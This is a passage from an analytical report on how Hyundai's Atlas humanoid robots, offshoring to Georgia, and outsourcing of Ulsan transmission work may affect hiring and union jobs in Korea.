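Atlas does not explain the whole drop. The rebuilding at Ulsan will leave existing workers in need of new posts. Carmakers also expect to need fewer people for electric cars, which have less than half as many parts, according to 설 (2026), in *65세 정년"vs"공장 해외 이전"…고용딜레마 빠진 車 업계*. And in 2023 Hyundai hired production workers for the first time in ten years, so it had stopped hiring for the line long before anyone considered using humanoids there.

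But robots can affect hiring before they arrive. A 25-year-old who joins Hyundai in 2028 can expect to stay until 2063, even if the retirement age does not rise. A company that expects Atlas to assemble cars from 2030 therefore has good reason to be careful about hiring now. Hyundai has not said that it is limiting hiring for this reason, and the public figures cannot show whether it is. If the letter's forecast is already coming true, it is probably through reduced hiring.

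Atlas may create some jobs in Korea too. 권 reported in October that Hyundai Mobis, the battery maker Samsung SDI and other Korean suppliers were preparing to supply parts for mass production in 2028. Apart from the Nvidia chips, most of the main parts are to come from Korean companies. These jobs would support Jang's forecast, but they would be at other firms and would not replace a line worker's post in Ulsan.

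The evidence that work is leaving the union's plants is stronger, though little of it concerns robots. The June talks about moving North American production support the union's warning, but tariffs alone could explain the move. Neither side has published figures on how much production the Korean plants have lost.

Robots may do some of the work that moves from Korea to Georgia. The Georgia plant started with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or roughly one robot for every two people, compared with one for every seven in a traditional car factory, according to Huxiu. The comparison is rough because it counts the staff of all shifts together, but it suggests that Korean workers can lose work to automation abroad even if their own plant gets no new robots.

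Hyundai can also move work out of its plants without sending it abroad. In June, it proposed to cut its transmission output in Ulsan from 360,000 to 200,000 and give the rest to its affiliate Hyundai Transys, as Jung (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor seeks to cut Ulsan transmission output by 45%*. The plan, which the union opposed, would take nearly half the work from those lines because of the decline of combustion engines and a decision to outsource.
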